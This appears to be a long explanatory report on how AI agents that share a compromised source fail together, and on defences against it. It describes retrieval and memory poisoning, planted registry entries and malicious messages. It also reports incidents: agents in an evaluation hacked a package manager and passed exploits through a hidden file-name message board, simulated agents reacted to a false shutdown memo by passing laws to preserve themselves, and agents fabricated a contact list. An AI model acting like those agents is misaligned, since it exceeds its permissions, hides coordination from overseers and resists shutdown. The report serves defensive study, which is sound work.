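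The failure is easier to notice when some agents reject the falsehood, because anyone who compares the answers can see that they differ. If each of five agents has a 60% chance of accepting the false line on a bad day (s = 0.6) and they judge separately, all five accept it on only about 8% of bad days, and they disagree on most of the others. But if the five run on the same model and always respond alike, they all accept it on 60% of bad days. A shared model can therefore hide a bad source even when it makes no agent more likely to believe that source.

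Gradient Institute advises people who monitor agents to treat unanimous answers to ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning. This is sensible because independent agents would normally disagree now and then on such questions. The advice doesn't help with a package name, because even independent agents ought to agree on that.

### Counting one source five times

Treating repeated reports from one source as separate pieces of evidence is called double counting. Its size is easiest to see in odds, where 4 to 1 means a probability of four in five. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new report:

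```
odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio
```

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a source's report has a ratio of 4 and that the odds were even beforehand. Five agents read the report and repeat it:

```
counted as one source:       1 × 4                  = 4 to 1
counted as five witnesses:   1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4  = 1,024 to 1
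```

The second calculation would be right if the agents had used five sources with independent errors. Here, after the first agent reports, the others would give the same report whether the claim was true or false, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Counting the same source more than once can reverse a decision. If the odds were 10 to 1 against the claim beforehand, counting the source once gives the claim a 29% probability, and counting it five times raises that to 99%.

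Additional agents provide some evidence if agents sometimes misread the source. Suppose the source is right 80% of the time and each agent independently misreports it 10% of the time. One agent's report then favors the claim by 2.8 to 1. Five matching reports favor it by almost exactly 4 to 1, because they leave little doubt about what the source says. No number of agents can raise the odds above 4 to 1, since all their information about the claim comes from the source. Multiplying the odds from the five reports as if they were independent would incorrectly give 187 to 1.

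Openly repeating a claim doesn't always make a language model more likely to accept it. Chen and colleagues found that repeating one source did not help an attacker, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that several agreeing messages usually influenced a model less than their separate effects would predict. But the 2026 study also found that models give weight to a claimed source even when nothing authenticates it. A model could therefore still treat agents that share a database as independent sources if they cite it under different names.

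Telling a model to count each source once is an obvious remedy, and *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares such rules with the exact Bayesian answer. It separately assesses whether a model obeys the rule and whether its estimate improves. When reports from one source overlap only in part, a model can obey the rule without improving its estimate. In the misreading example, an aggregator that kept only the first report would stop at 2.8 to 1 and lose the correction from the other four.

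People who use language models to judge other models' work can make the same mistake if they treat the judges' errors as independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten such judges, with an average error correlation of 0.21, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors.

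### What an aggregator inherits

Many systems have an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' reports into one answer. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested whether a strong aggregator would catch a worker's error. Each question had two possible answers and was about a short fictional passage, so the models could not answer from memory. A worker first answered correctly, and then an attacking agent tried to persuade it of the wrong answer. The worker then wrote a report for the aggregator, which saw neither the attacker's argument nor the passage.

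Wang and Mannby used five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5:

| What the aggregator received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A report from a worker that nobody had attacked | 0 of 780 |
| A report from a worker under attack | 94.7% to 98.0%, depending on the aggregator |
| A report from a worker under attack, with the original passage | 0 of 780 |

When the attack changed the worker's answer, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. The last row shows that the aggregators could answer the questions, but when they were given only a report, they had nothing to check it against. Asking all five aggregators would have produced a confident and almost unanimous wrong answer from models made by three companies.

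A summary can also remove the reasons for doubt. In another test, Wang and Mannby planted forged records among genuine files and had Claude Code search them. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, it noticed the missing line in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once. When it had to send the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to search and report back, it accepted the claim 75 times.

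Haiku's report mentioned the problem with the record's origin in 96 of the 180 runs. Opus then accepted the claim in 21 of those 96 runs, compared with 54 of the other 84. The mention may not have caused the difference, since nobody assigned it at random, and under another type of forgery the same omission did not predict errors. Still, even when the report included the warning, Opus did much worse than when it read the same record itself.

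### When the original record is false

The original passage protected the aggregators because the attacker had left it unaltered and misled the worker by argument instead. In the registry case, the attacker changed the record itself. An aggregator that insisted on seeing the entry would read the same false installation line as the worker and have one more reason to believe it.

Wang and Mannby's forged files come closer to that case. After they removed both flaws from one type of forgery, Claude Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 175 of 180 runs when it read the files itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, accepted it in all 180. Having a smaller model do the search made no significant difference, because the stronger model was already failing in nearly every run. These models could still have found the genuine record among the files. The thousand coding agents would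 not have that chance, because an attacker who edits a registry entry replaces the correct line.

The paper claims that strong models made almost no errors in over 1,000 direct trials, but this claim covers only forgeries that those models usually caught. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a notice of correction in 172 of 180 runs, even with both flaws present.

Wang and Mannby also tried adding a verifier, an agent that checks the answer. Without one, the system gave the false answer in 15 of 40 runs. A verifier that required a quotation from the original record reduced this to 3, and one that was warned only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between 1 and 3. The warning is promising because it is easy to add and doesn't require anyone to know which record is false. But a suspicious agent still has to find a flaw or a conflicting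 record, and there is neither to find when the only entry has been cleanly edited. Suspicion can also make an agent reject something real, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with an agent framework in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Agents can reach a false conclusion even when everything they read is accurate. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of accurate fragments and inferred a connection between them that nobody had verified. More than half still accepted the resulting rumour under a majority vote, and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The judge could confirm every fragment, but the error was in the connection the agents had inferred.

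### Remedies that need a dissenter

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to recover the correct answer when only a minority of agents has it. *The Consensus Trap* gives the example of five agents that recommend a hotel for a group. Three have a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor's hotel. The other two notice that it has too few rooms, but they are outvoted.

The paper proves that no rule that treats all agents and all answers alike can fix this from the final answers alone. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. The three may be right, or they may be the ones with the hidden instruction, but the rule receives the same votes either way. A rule that usually sides with the three when they are right will therefore also usually side with them when they are wrong.

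Its remedy is to let the agents write one answer together, taking turns to add a short passage. An agent that spots the shortage of rooms can then say so before the group has decided, and the next agent reads the objection. With three misled agents and two honest ones, the expected direction of the answer improves if

```
2 × (gain from an honest turn) > 3 × (harm from a misled turn)
```

An honest turn must therefore help more than 1.5 times as much as a misled turn hurts. The paper reports that accuracy improved substantially on mathematics, logic and tracking problems when most agents were misled.

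*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* uses the term "confabulation consensus" for when agents share a bias and converge on the same wrong reasoning. Its method splits each agent's reasoning into steps and arranges them in a tree that branches where the agents diverge. Another model, trained to ignore how many agents support each branch, then compares the evidence on the branches. When a minority of agents was right and a majority vote would therefore have failed, this method found the correct answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems.

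Neither remedy helps when every agent accepts the falsehood. There is then no honest turn in the joint answer and no branch to compare.

Agents that reject a false claim from the shared source still need an argument that the others can check. This is easy in mathematics, where the question contains what is needed to expose a bad step. *The Consensus Trap* misled some agents with private instructions and gave the others the original question, and it leaves other causes of error to later work. Agents cannot work out a package name by reasoning. One might object that the name looks unfamiliar, but the others can answer by quoting the registry, and a judge that compares their arguments may well find the quotation stronger. Both remedies are therefore better suited to errors of reasoning than to errors from a shared source.

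### When agents write what others read

Agents also add to the sources that other agents read, by editing company wikis, publishing code or posting on websites. If ten agents read one false page and each publishes a page repeating it, the next agent finds eleven pages making the same false claim. If that agent treats each page as independent evidence favoring the claim by 4 to 1, the combined evidence seems to favor it by about 4 million to 1, even though ten of the pages only repeat the first. Correcting the original page also leaves the ten copies uncorrected.

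Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loop in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They compare it to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, and cite a real case involving a non-existent wristband. In their experiment, one agent promoted a false claim to five others for ten rounds. In each round, the agents searched a small simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. The experiment used 540 claims about invented things that none of the simulated web's background pages mentioned.

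When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. By the last round, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message which others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average, at 35%, and the small open model Qwen3-32B had the highest, at 94.5%.

The agents nearly always accepted or rejected a claim together. When all the agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and could message one another, the average agent accepted 47% of the claims, and all five accepted the same 46%. If each had decided independently, with a 47% chance of accepting any claim, all five would have accepted the same claim only about 2% of the time. Some of the agreement arose because certain claims were easier to believe than others. But an observer who took unanimous acceptance as a sign of truth would have been wrong on nearly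 half of these claims.

Yu and colleagues then removed channels one at a time, using agents on the model Qwen3-8B:

| What the agents could use | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 4.1% |
| Private memory | 6.6% |
| Messages from other agents | 27.5% |
| The shared web | 85.0% |
| All three channels | 84.4% |

The shared web alone misled the agents as often as everything combined. With only the shared web, no agent received a message from another, yet all five accepted 84.8% of the claims. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.98, so the five agents provided little more independent evidence than one agent would have.

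This experiment is the most direct evidence that agents can fail together through a common source without talking to one another. It is also close to the worst case, because the agents ran on the same model, searched with the same words and found no competing pages. None had a separate web to search, so the experiment does not show how much a second source would have reduced the agreement.

The agents' own articles made little difference. When the five agents were not allowed to publish, average acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%. Acceptance had little room to rise because one false article among ten search results already persuaded the model 88% of the time. A claim that began with weaker support might gain much more from agents repeating it, but this experiment did not test that.

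Yu and colleagues also silenced the promoting agent halfway through. Its articles and the other agents' memories remained, and average acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. Adding an article that refuted the claim reduced acceptance to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28%. After the correction, only 11% of the claims were still accepted by all five agents.

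Most of these results come from groups where the promoting agent and its audience ran on the same model. When Qwen3-8B promoted 100 of the claims to agents running on Claude Opus 5, the agents accepted 10%. The smaller model's articles may have been less convincing, or Opus may be more easily persuaded by text like its own.

### Eight simulated worlds

In Emergence World 2, a larger simulation, agents did more than judge claims. The start-up Emergence released the results in September, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). Inc. Russia reports that each world had ten agents that earned a digital currency, voted, built tools and kept memories. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Barkley counts seven worlds, perhaps leaving out the mixed one. The world on xAI's Grok ended on the fourth day, when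 its agents ran out of energy, so fewer than the original 80 agents faced the attacks.

Emergence first sent the agents messages with a link to a malicious page, and later put the hostile instructions in the messages themselves. In all seven remaining worlds, agents recognised the danger and warned others. Some kept interacting with the material anyway, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science points out that someone who checked just after the attack could have thought the problem was solved.

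The 46-hour figure comes from a single agent, but *Bad Memory* (2026) found a similar weakness in two other agent systems. Models that refused a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could act on it. Some moved risky instructions to a more trusted place. An agent's public warning is therefore poor evidence that it has discarded the material.

On the tenth day, every agent received a false memo from the world's supposed administrator saying that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including their world. None of the worlds' agents verified the memo before they began acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the agents on Gemini had passed a law to preserve their heritage, and over the next five days they approved several constitutional changes, including abolishing their central bank. Agents on DeepSeek published a refutation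 after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version continued to circulate. Those on Claude took two days to refute it publicly, and by then they had built further beliefs around the threat.

All the agents read the memo at the same moment, as they might a false entry in a shared registry, so the simulation cannot show how far the story would have spread by conversation alone. Each single-model world ran only once, so the differences in speed between DeepSeek and Claude may be due as much to chance as to the models.

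### The message board in the package manager

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared source during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson describes the incident from a talk that OpenAI's researchers gave at the Black Hat conference in August. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they had broken into an internal package manager, a system that supplies software packages. One agent left messages in file names there, and others read them and added their own.

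Some agents used exploits that others had posted on the board during the attack on Hugging Face. One reasoned that it should continue because its "peers" were doing so. If those peers were following the same board, this was a form of double counting, and their number was not evidence that the attack was permitted. OpenAI at one point cleared the original board without knowing it was there, and the agents later set it up again.

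The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A repository can therefore connect agents that never run at the same time.

Nobody yet knows how strongly the board changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that read it may have been the most inclined to join in. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and was using models with weakened refusals. Measuring the board's effect would require running the same agents on the same task with and without access to it. Agents that would have objected to the attack may never have found the board, which may explain why there was no evidence, when Anderson wrote in August, that any agent had tried to report or stop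 it.

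## How to limit the damage from one compromised source

Agents that share a source often fail to notice when it is wrong, so their owners need protections that don't depend on an agent objecting. The simplest is to look up the answer in more than one source.

### Several sources

Suppose an agent reads three sources, each compromised on 1% of days, and acts only when at least two give the same answer. If the compromises are independent, the chance of a wrong answer is

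```
two bad sources:     3 × 0.01² × 0.99   = 0.000297
three bad sources:   0.01³              = 0.000001
total                                   = 0.000298, or about 0.03%
```

This is a worst case because it assumes the bad sources all give the same false answer. Two sources with unrelated mistakes would usually contradict each other, and the agent would stop.

Now suppose that all three sources also copy from a hidden upstream supplier that is compromised on 0.5% of days:

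```
0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 = 0.0053, or about 0.53%
```

The upstream now causes about 94% of the failures, so using five such sources and requiring three to agree would reduce the failure rate only to 0.50%. The agent is still better off than with just one of these sources, which would mislead it on 1.5% of days, but most of the benefit is gone.

Three sources also require three lookups, and on about 3% of days one of them disagrees with the others. If the owner required all three to agree, the independent failure rate would fall to one in a million, but any single bad source could then stop the agent from working. For a registry entry, the second source might be the library's own code repository, if the registry doesn't copy its text from there.

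To find out whether sources are independent, a buyer can ask each supplier where its content comes from and put the answer in the contract. The buyer can then check the answer by planting pages and looking for identical quirks, which exposed some of ChatGPT's suppliers. Matching errors are more informative than matching correct answers, since good sources agree anyway. Waiting for real failures takes too long. Two sources that share the upstream in the example would fail together about once in 200 days, so there is a 16% chance of a full year without a joint failure. The tests also need to be repeated, because suppliers change.

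BrightLocal, which sells search-marketing software, responded to Google's altered pages by adding more data suppliers, according to Search Engine Journal. This protects the company if one supplier loses access to Google, but not if Google changes what it sends to all of them. On 18 November, deliveries from all five of Nozzle's suppliers fell at the same time.

Agents that run on different models can still fail together if they trust the same source. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it contained the list, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, spending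 more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The agents ran on different companies' models but read the same files, and they also exchanged messages, so the file was not their only connection.

### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten search results together, one bad page can affect how it interprets the other nine. RobustRAG, which Xiang and others introduced in 2024, prevents this. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that the model answers the question from each document separately, and software then combines the answers. One version looks for keywords that recur across the answers, and another combines the model's predictions as it writes the final answer. The method comes with a proof that it still returns an accurate answer if the attacker plants no more than a certain number of documents, even if the attacker knows exactly how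 the defence works.

A simple vote shows why such a guarantee is possible. If two of ten retrieved pages are malicious, they can contribute at most two false answers, so three good pages with the right answer will outvote them. But if only one of the eight good pages mentions the subject, the false answer wins by two to one. The protection therefore depends on how many good pages contain the answer, and for an obscure software package there may be only one.

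The guarantee no longer holds once most of the retrieved documents are bad. In the PoisonedRAG tests, the planted texts could fill all five retrieval slots, leaving no legitimate documents to outvote them. The same problem arises with a false registry entry, which is often the only document the agent retrieves.

Reading each document separately also takes more computation, since ten documents require ten answers. It works badly when the answer is spread over several documents, for example when one page specifies which version to use and another gives the command to install it.

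Later methods change how the documents are chosen or combined. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) samples large sets of documents, favouring the more reliable ones, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. It can use a document's rank as a sign of reliability. Using rank helps against a planted page that ranks low, but can give the wrong pages more weight if the ranking has changed, as Google's did in autumn 2026.

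*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups from the retrieved texts and combines numerical representations of them. In its default test, the software retrieved eight texts, one of them poisoned, and drew groups of three. Of the 56 possible groups, 35 contain no poisoned text, but only 4 would if four of the texts were poisoned. The default test is therefore much easier for the defence than one in which an attacker has filled most of the results.

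*RAGSentinel* also describes a method called AstuteRAG, which compares the retrieved documents with what the model learned in training. This provides a second source, except for packages that appeared after the training ended.

### How the voting rule changes the result

The same set of answers can produce different winners depending on how the software counts the votes. Sharma (2026) tested this in *SMSR* on an agent whose long-term memory many users share. The memory contained a fictional company's policies, such as its spending limits, and an attacker added a false policy. For each question, the agent wrote five answers, each based on a separate random draw of five entries from those it had retrieved. The software then chose the winning answer.

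In one round of 15 questions, the attack succeeded on 14 when the software chose the most common wording. With the same answers, it succeeded on only 2 when the model that wrote them also labelled each one as correct, malicious or neither and the software counted the labels. The false answers usually repeated the same claim in the same words, while the harmless ones tended to say in different ways that the agent didn't know. Two false answers could therefore beat three harmless ones, which each counted as a separate answer with one vote.

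The gap of 80 percentage points was partly luck. Over 450 trials, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time under the second rule, and Sharma did not run as many trials of the first rule. In real use, nobody would know beforehand which answer was malicious, so the software would have to group answers by meaning instead. That should still prevent different wordings of "I don't know" from splitting the vote.

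Sharma also calculated a maximum success rate for the attack. If the agent retrieves 20 entries, of which t are false, the chance that a sample of five contains no false entry is

```
C(20 - t, 5) / C(20, 5)
```

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five entries from n. With one false entry, this is 75%. The attacker needs to win at least three of the five votes, and the chance that at least three samples contain the false entry is 10.4%. The maximum rises quickly as the attacker adds entries:

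| False entries | Maximum, 20 entries retrieved | Measured | Maximum, 10 true entries plus the false ones | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | not tested | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | not tested | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The guarantee is of little use with three false entries, even though 17 of the 20 are still true. About 60% of samples then contain at least one false entry, and the calculation assumes that one is enough to mislead the model. The measured rates are close to the maximum, so this assumption was nearly right in these tests. It might be too pessimistic when several true entries answer the same question.

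The defence lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, and each question needed five answers and five labels. A simpler method with no guarantee compares the agent's answer with the one the model gives without the memory, and uses the model's answer if they differ. Against one false entry, it did at least as well as the first defence, with the attack succeeding 3.8% of the time compared with 8.0%. However, it might also reject a true company policy that the model has never seen.

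### Comparing a source with its own history

A second source isn't always available, but an owner can compare today's answer with earlier ones. AccuRanker did this when Google began sending altered pages to rank trackers. Search Engine Journal reports that AccuRanker first discards shortened pages and requests them again in a new browser session. It then lists the sites that appeared on the first page of results for the same search on at least two of the previous three days. If fewer than half of those sites are on the new page, it requests the page again. If the repeat request returns the same new sites, AccuRanker accepts the change as real.

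Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pages are altered and another 10 have really changed. If a fifth of the alterations survive a second request, AccuRanker's rule reduces the number of altered pages accepted from 80 to 16. It also accepts all 10 real changes if they repeat. This takes 90 extra requests. The one-fifth figure comes from Nozzle's finding that 80% of alterations lasted for a single reading, but requests made minutes apart might give a different result.

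A stricter rule would stop more altered pages but would also delay or reject more real changes. SEOmonitor, another rank-tracking company, may keep showing a site's old position for up to two daily updates after an unusually large drop. This makes its customers less likely to see a false drop, but they learn of a real one late. If AccuRanker raised its threshold from half of the usual sites to nine in ten, it would treat many ordinary pages as suspect, because normal pages in Nozzle's data shared only 88.5% of their sites with the previous one.

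History checks have other gaps:

- About one in 20 desktop pages and one in 12 mobile pages have too little history for AccuRanker's check.
- A gradual change can pass. An attacker could replace five of ten usual sites on the first day and the other five on the third, when the first replacements would already count as usual.
- The signs of a fault can change. SEOmonitor says that around 9 October, many of the incorrect results lost the features its earlier check relied on. Over the next few days, about 10% of the search phrases it monitored had problems, and on 13 October it began comparing each result with the phrase's recent history.

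AccuRanker's rule also wouldn't protect the thousand coding agents. A history check would detect that the installation line had changed, but a second request would return the same false line, which would satisfy the rule. Repeating a request can expose a fault in one delivery, but not a lasting change to the source. For installation instructions, the software should keep the old version until the library's maintainers confirm the new one.

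### Test queries with known answers

An owner can also test a source by regularly asking it questions whose answers the owner already knows. This works well for faults that affect the whole source. If an attacker took over a registry and changed every installation line, a single test query would reveal the change.

Random checks work less well when only one entry is bad. If a company checks a random 100 of a registry's 10,000 entries every hour, it has a 1% chance each time of including the altered entry and a 21% chance of finding it within a day. With the same effort, the company would do better to check the entries its own agents use most.

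For faults that affect individual requests, the chance of seeing at least one bad result in n queries is

```
1 - (1 - share of bad results)^n
```

If Google alters 8% of pages, 20 test queries have an 81% chance of returning at least one altered page. The test queries must use the same supplier and settings as the agents' queries, because the share of altered pages differed between Nozzle's collection routes. They must also resemble ordinary queries, or a dishonest source could recognize the tests and answer only those correctly.

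A company can test its agents in a similar way. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults, such as contradictory tool results, into a test system and measuring whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers. A company could put a false installation line in a private copy of the registry to estimate s, the share of its agents that accept the falsehood, before a real attack. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known errors to the actions that people review, to measure how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload.

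### Signatures and pinned versions

A registry can use digital signatures to make tampering harder. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the library's maintainers sign their entry, the agents' software can reject a line that somebody else inserted.

In Sharma's tests, attackers who wrote false entries directly into the memory succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases when there was no defence. Filters that looked for suspicious words or unusual text only lowered this to between 87% and 100%. When the software accepted only signed entries, the attackers never succeeded. But signing did not help when the attacker was a legitimate user, because the system signed the false entries like any others, and the success rate was again 93% to 100%.

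A signature proves where an entry came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed records of agents' actions, which commit the signer to the record but don't prove that the action happened.

Keys also need careful management. Sharma's system uses one secret key both to sign and to verify entries. This suits a memory that a single company controls but not a public registry, where every reader would need the secret. Replacing the key invalidates all older entries unless the company signs them again.

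A false statement can have a valid signature, as the 2011 attack on DigiNotar showed. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to sign certificates confirming which website they have reached. An intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Most browsers accepted the Google certificate because its signature was genuine. Google's Chrome rejected it because DigiNotar was not on Chrome's built-in list of authorities that could sign for Google. A user in Iran reported Chrome's warning in late August, more than a month after the intruder had issued the certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it soon went bankrupt.

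Chrome's list was a form of pinning. An agent's owner can similarly pin a version of a skill by recording its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. Pinning delays security fixes, and it doesn't protect an owner who pinned a version that was already bad. The hash also doesn't cover outside pages that the skill links to, and AIR's test skill linked to one.

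### Public logs

After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs. Chrome now rejects new certificates unless they come with evidence that a log has accepted them. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. Software calculates a hash of each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved it could detect the alteration. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries includes a particular entry.

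A registry could log its edits in the same way. The library's maintainers would then see any change to the installation line that they had not made. If the agents' software also refused any line missing from the log, an attacker who controlled the registry could not show the maintainers the correct line and the agents a false one without leaving a record. Maintainers and agents would also need to compare the final hashes they received, in case the log's operator kept two versions of the log.

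A log doesn't prevent the first failures. In the example where each agent makes two queries a day, the first agent reads the false line after 43 seconds on average, probably before any maintainer looks at the log. If the entry's author planted the false line, there may be nobody to object.

A log of documents doesn't expose a biased ranking either. When the operator swapped the positions of two of the ten honest reports about a library upgrade, the agents reversed their decision, but the log would have stayed the same because no report had changed. An operator could publish its results for a fixed set of queries so that outsiders could see when the order changed. They couldn't tell from these results whether the new order was fair, since there is no correct order to compare it with. Results that depend on the user's location or history would be even harder to log.

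### Staged release and recall

A registry can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few agents first. Suppose it sends the new installation line to 10 of the thousand agents, then to 100, then to all of them. With s at 0.6, the false line misleads 6 agents at the first stage, 60 by the second and 600 by the third. If there is a 50% chance of somebody noticing the problem at each of the first two stages, the expected number of misled agents is

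```
0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 600 = 168
```

instead of 600. The improvement comes entirely from the chance of noticing. If nobody monitors the early stages, all 600 agents install the wrong package, only later. An attacker can also wait until the release is complete before doing any harm. The same stages slow down an urgent security fix, so a registry needs a faster route for emergencies, and an attacker may try to use it.

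Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly recommend increasing exposure to possible harm gradually when testing groups of agents. They point out that a group can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe. A test on ten agents may therefore miss a problem that appears only when a thousand act at once, such as a fall in prices.

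If a bad update gets through, the registry has to recall it. Restoring the correct entry protects agents that read it later, but agents that have already installed the package need a separate warning. Their software could, for example, check a list of withdrawn entries every hour and stop using anything on it. An attacker who controlled the registry could suppress the list or add genuine packages to it, so it is safer for another organisation to host and sign it.

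Owners also need to know which document caused a bad answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this tracing as a separate stage of defence, after retrieval, re-ranking and writing the answer. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, in which software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label as the data passes between agents. If a registry entry turned out to be false, investigators could use its label to find reports and wiki pages that repeated it. The label is lost if an agent or a person copies the claim by a route the software doesn't monitor.

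### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some false content will get past all these checks, and the harm then depends on what the agent can do. If a coding agent installs new packages in an isolated environment that holds no passwords, the wrong package can't steal any. But the agent also can't finish tasks that need those passwords until a person or another program grants access.

Reid and colleagues suggest having an agent with no permissions read the untrusted material and paraphrase it for another agent that can act. The first agent could not obey a planted instruction to send passwords somewhere, and its paraphrase may remove the instruction. A false package name would still reach the second agent, because an accurate paraphrase has to repeat it. The second agent therefore still needs a check on the name before installing anything.

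An owner can require a delay before steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deletion. In 2013, the Associated Press corrected the hacked tweet within about four minutes, and in 2008, Bloomberg reported United's denial 23 minutes after the old story reached its service. A half-hour delay on sales prompted by news would have been long enough for both corrections to arrive, but it would also make an agent slow to respond to true news. The agent should check the source again before it acts, because waiting alone doesn't prevent the error. If every agent waits for exactly the same time, they may all act together when the delay ends.

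Human approval is another option, but people can review only so many requests. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests lead reviewers to approve by reflex. They recommend capping reviewers' workload and slowing or pausing less important agents when requests exceed the cap. Without these measures, a team that normally reviews 20 actions would have to choose between a long queue and careless approvals on the day when 604 agents fail together.

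### Automatic halts and inventories

Many agents changing their behaviour at the same time can be a sign of trouble, even if each change looks normal. An automatic halt, or circuit breaker, uses this sign to pause them. Suppose a monitor pauses installations once 30 of the thousand agents have installed the same previously unused package. With s at 0.6 and two queries per agent a day, the thirtieth agent would do so after about 37 minutes:

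```
1,000 × 0.6 × [1 - exp(-2t)] = 30,   so t = 0.026 days
```

Without a halt, 236 agents would have installed the package within six hours.

The same rule would pause agents when a popular library adopted a genuine new package. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more agents fail before the halt. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay just below it, or trigger the halt to stop everyone's work. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the trigger conditions secret in shared environments and using several levels of response, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system. They acknowledge that thresholds for individual agents are difficult to choose.

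Halting all the agents also requires someone who can monitor all of them. If each of the thousand agents belongs to a different company, no company sees more than one new package, so none would notice 30. The registry's operator might notice a surge in requests for one entry, and the package's host might notice the downloads, but neither can necessarily pause the agents.

Within a company, an inventory of which agents use which source makes both halts and recalls more precise. A useful record for one agent might look like this:

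| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Documentation registry |
| How the agent reaches it | An MCP server run by a supplier |
| Known upstream | The library's code repository |
| Version last used | Entry fingerprint and time of retrieval |
| What the agent can do with the answer | Install packages in the test environment |
| Fallback | Last version that a person approved |
| Person responsible | The owner of the coding project |

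With an inventory of the sources each agent uses, a company can pause the agents that depend on a compromised source and leave the others running. The inventory can also show that two apparently separate suppliers rely on the same index. But it can become inaccurate, because upstream suppliers may change without telling customers and agents can find new sources while they work. Restricting agents to listed sources would keep the inventory accurate, but it would also prevent them from using good sources that nobody had listed.

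### Who can act when nobody owns the population

In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues assign responsibility according to how much authority the agents' operators have in common:

| Setting | Who can act | What the framework asks for |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | That organisation | Logs of what each agent did, a named person responsible for each agent, tests of the whole system, and the power to stop agents and reverse their actions |
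| Several organisations share an agreed set of rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared environment | Shared incident reports, joint tests, common logs that reveal tampering, and monitoring of the whole population |
| Agents meet in an open environment | Each organisation for its own agents, and infrastructure operators for their own services | Treating outside tools as untrusted, limits on spending and on the rate of actions, and voluntary standards for identity and signing |

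The thousand coding agents belong in the last row. Each company can limit its own agent's permissions, but it cannot inspect or stop the other 999. For shared tool registries, Reid and colleagues want publishers to sign their releases, and registry operators to vet tools and quickly withdraw bad ones. Signing only helps if the agents' software verifies the signatures.

Such measures can work without a central authority. Vercel and Microsoft, for example, could take down the altered Paperclip skills without controlling the agents that had installed them.

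A failure that crosses several registries and marketplaces would be harder to contain, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt it. The necessary methods exist separately, in stock-market circuit breakers, registries that can restore earlier versions, and teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine them, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' agents to prevent a wider failure. The framework leaves lawmakers and regulators to decide whether to require such cooperation.

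Operators also have little public evidence to help them choose between controls. Companies often keep failures private to protect their reputations. Kumar and colleagues statistically analyzed 487 incidents but left out the results of safety controls because the public sources did not report those results well enough.
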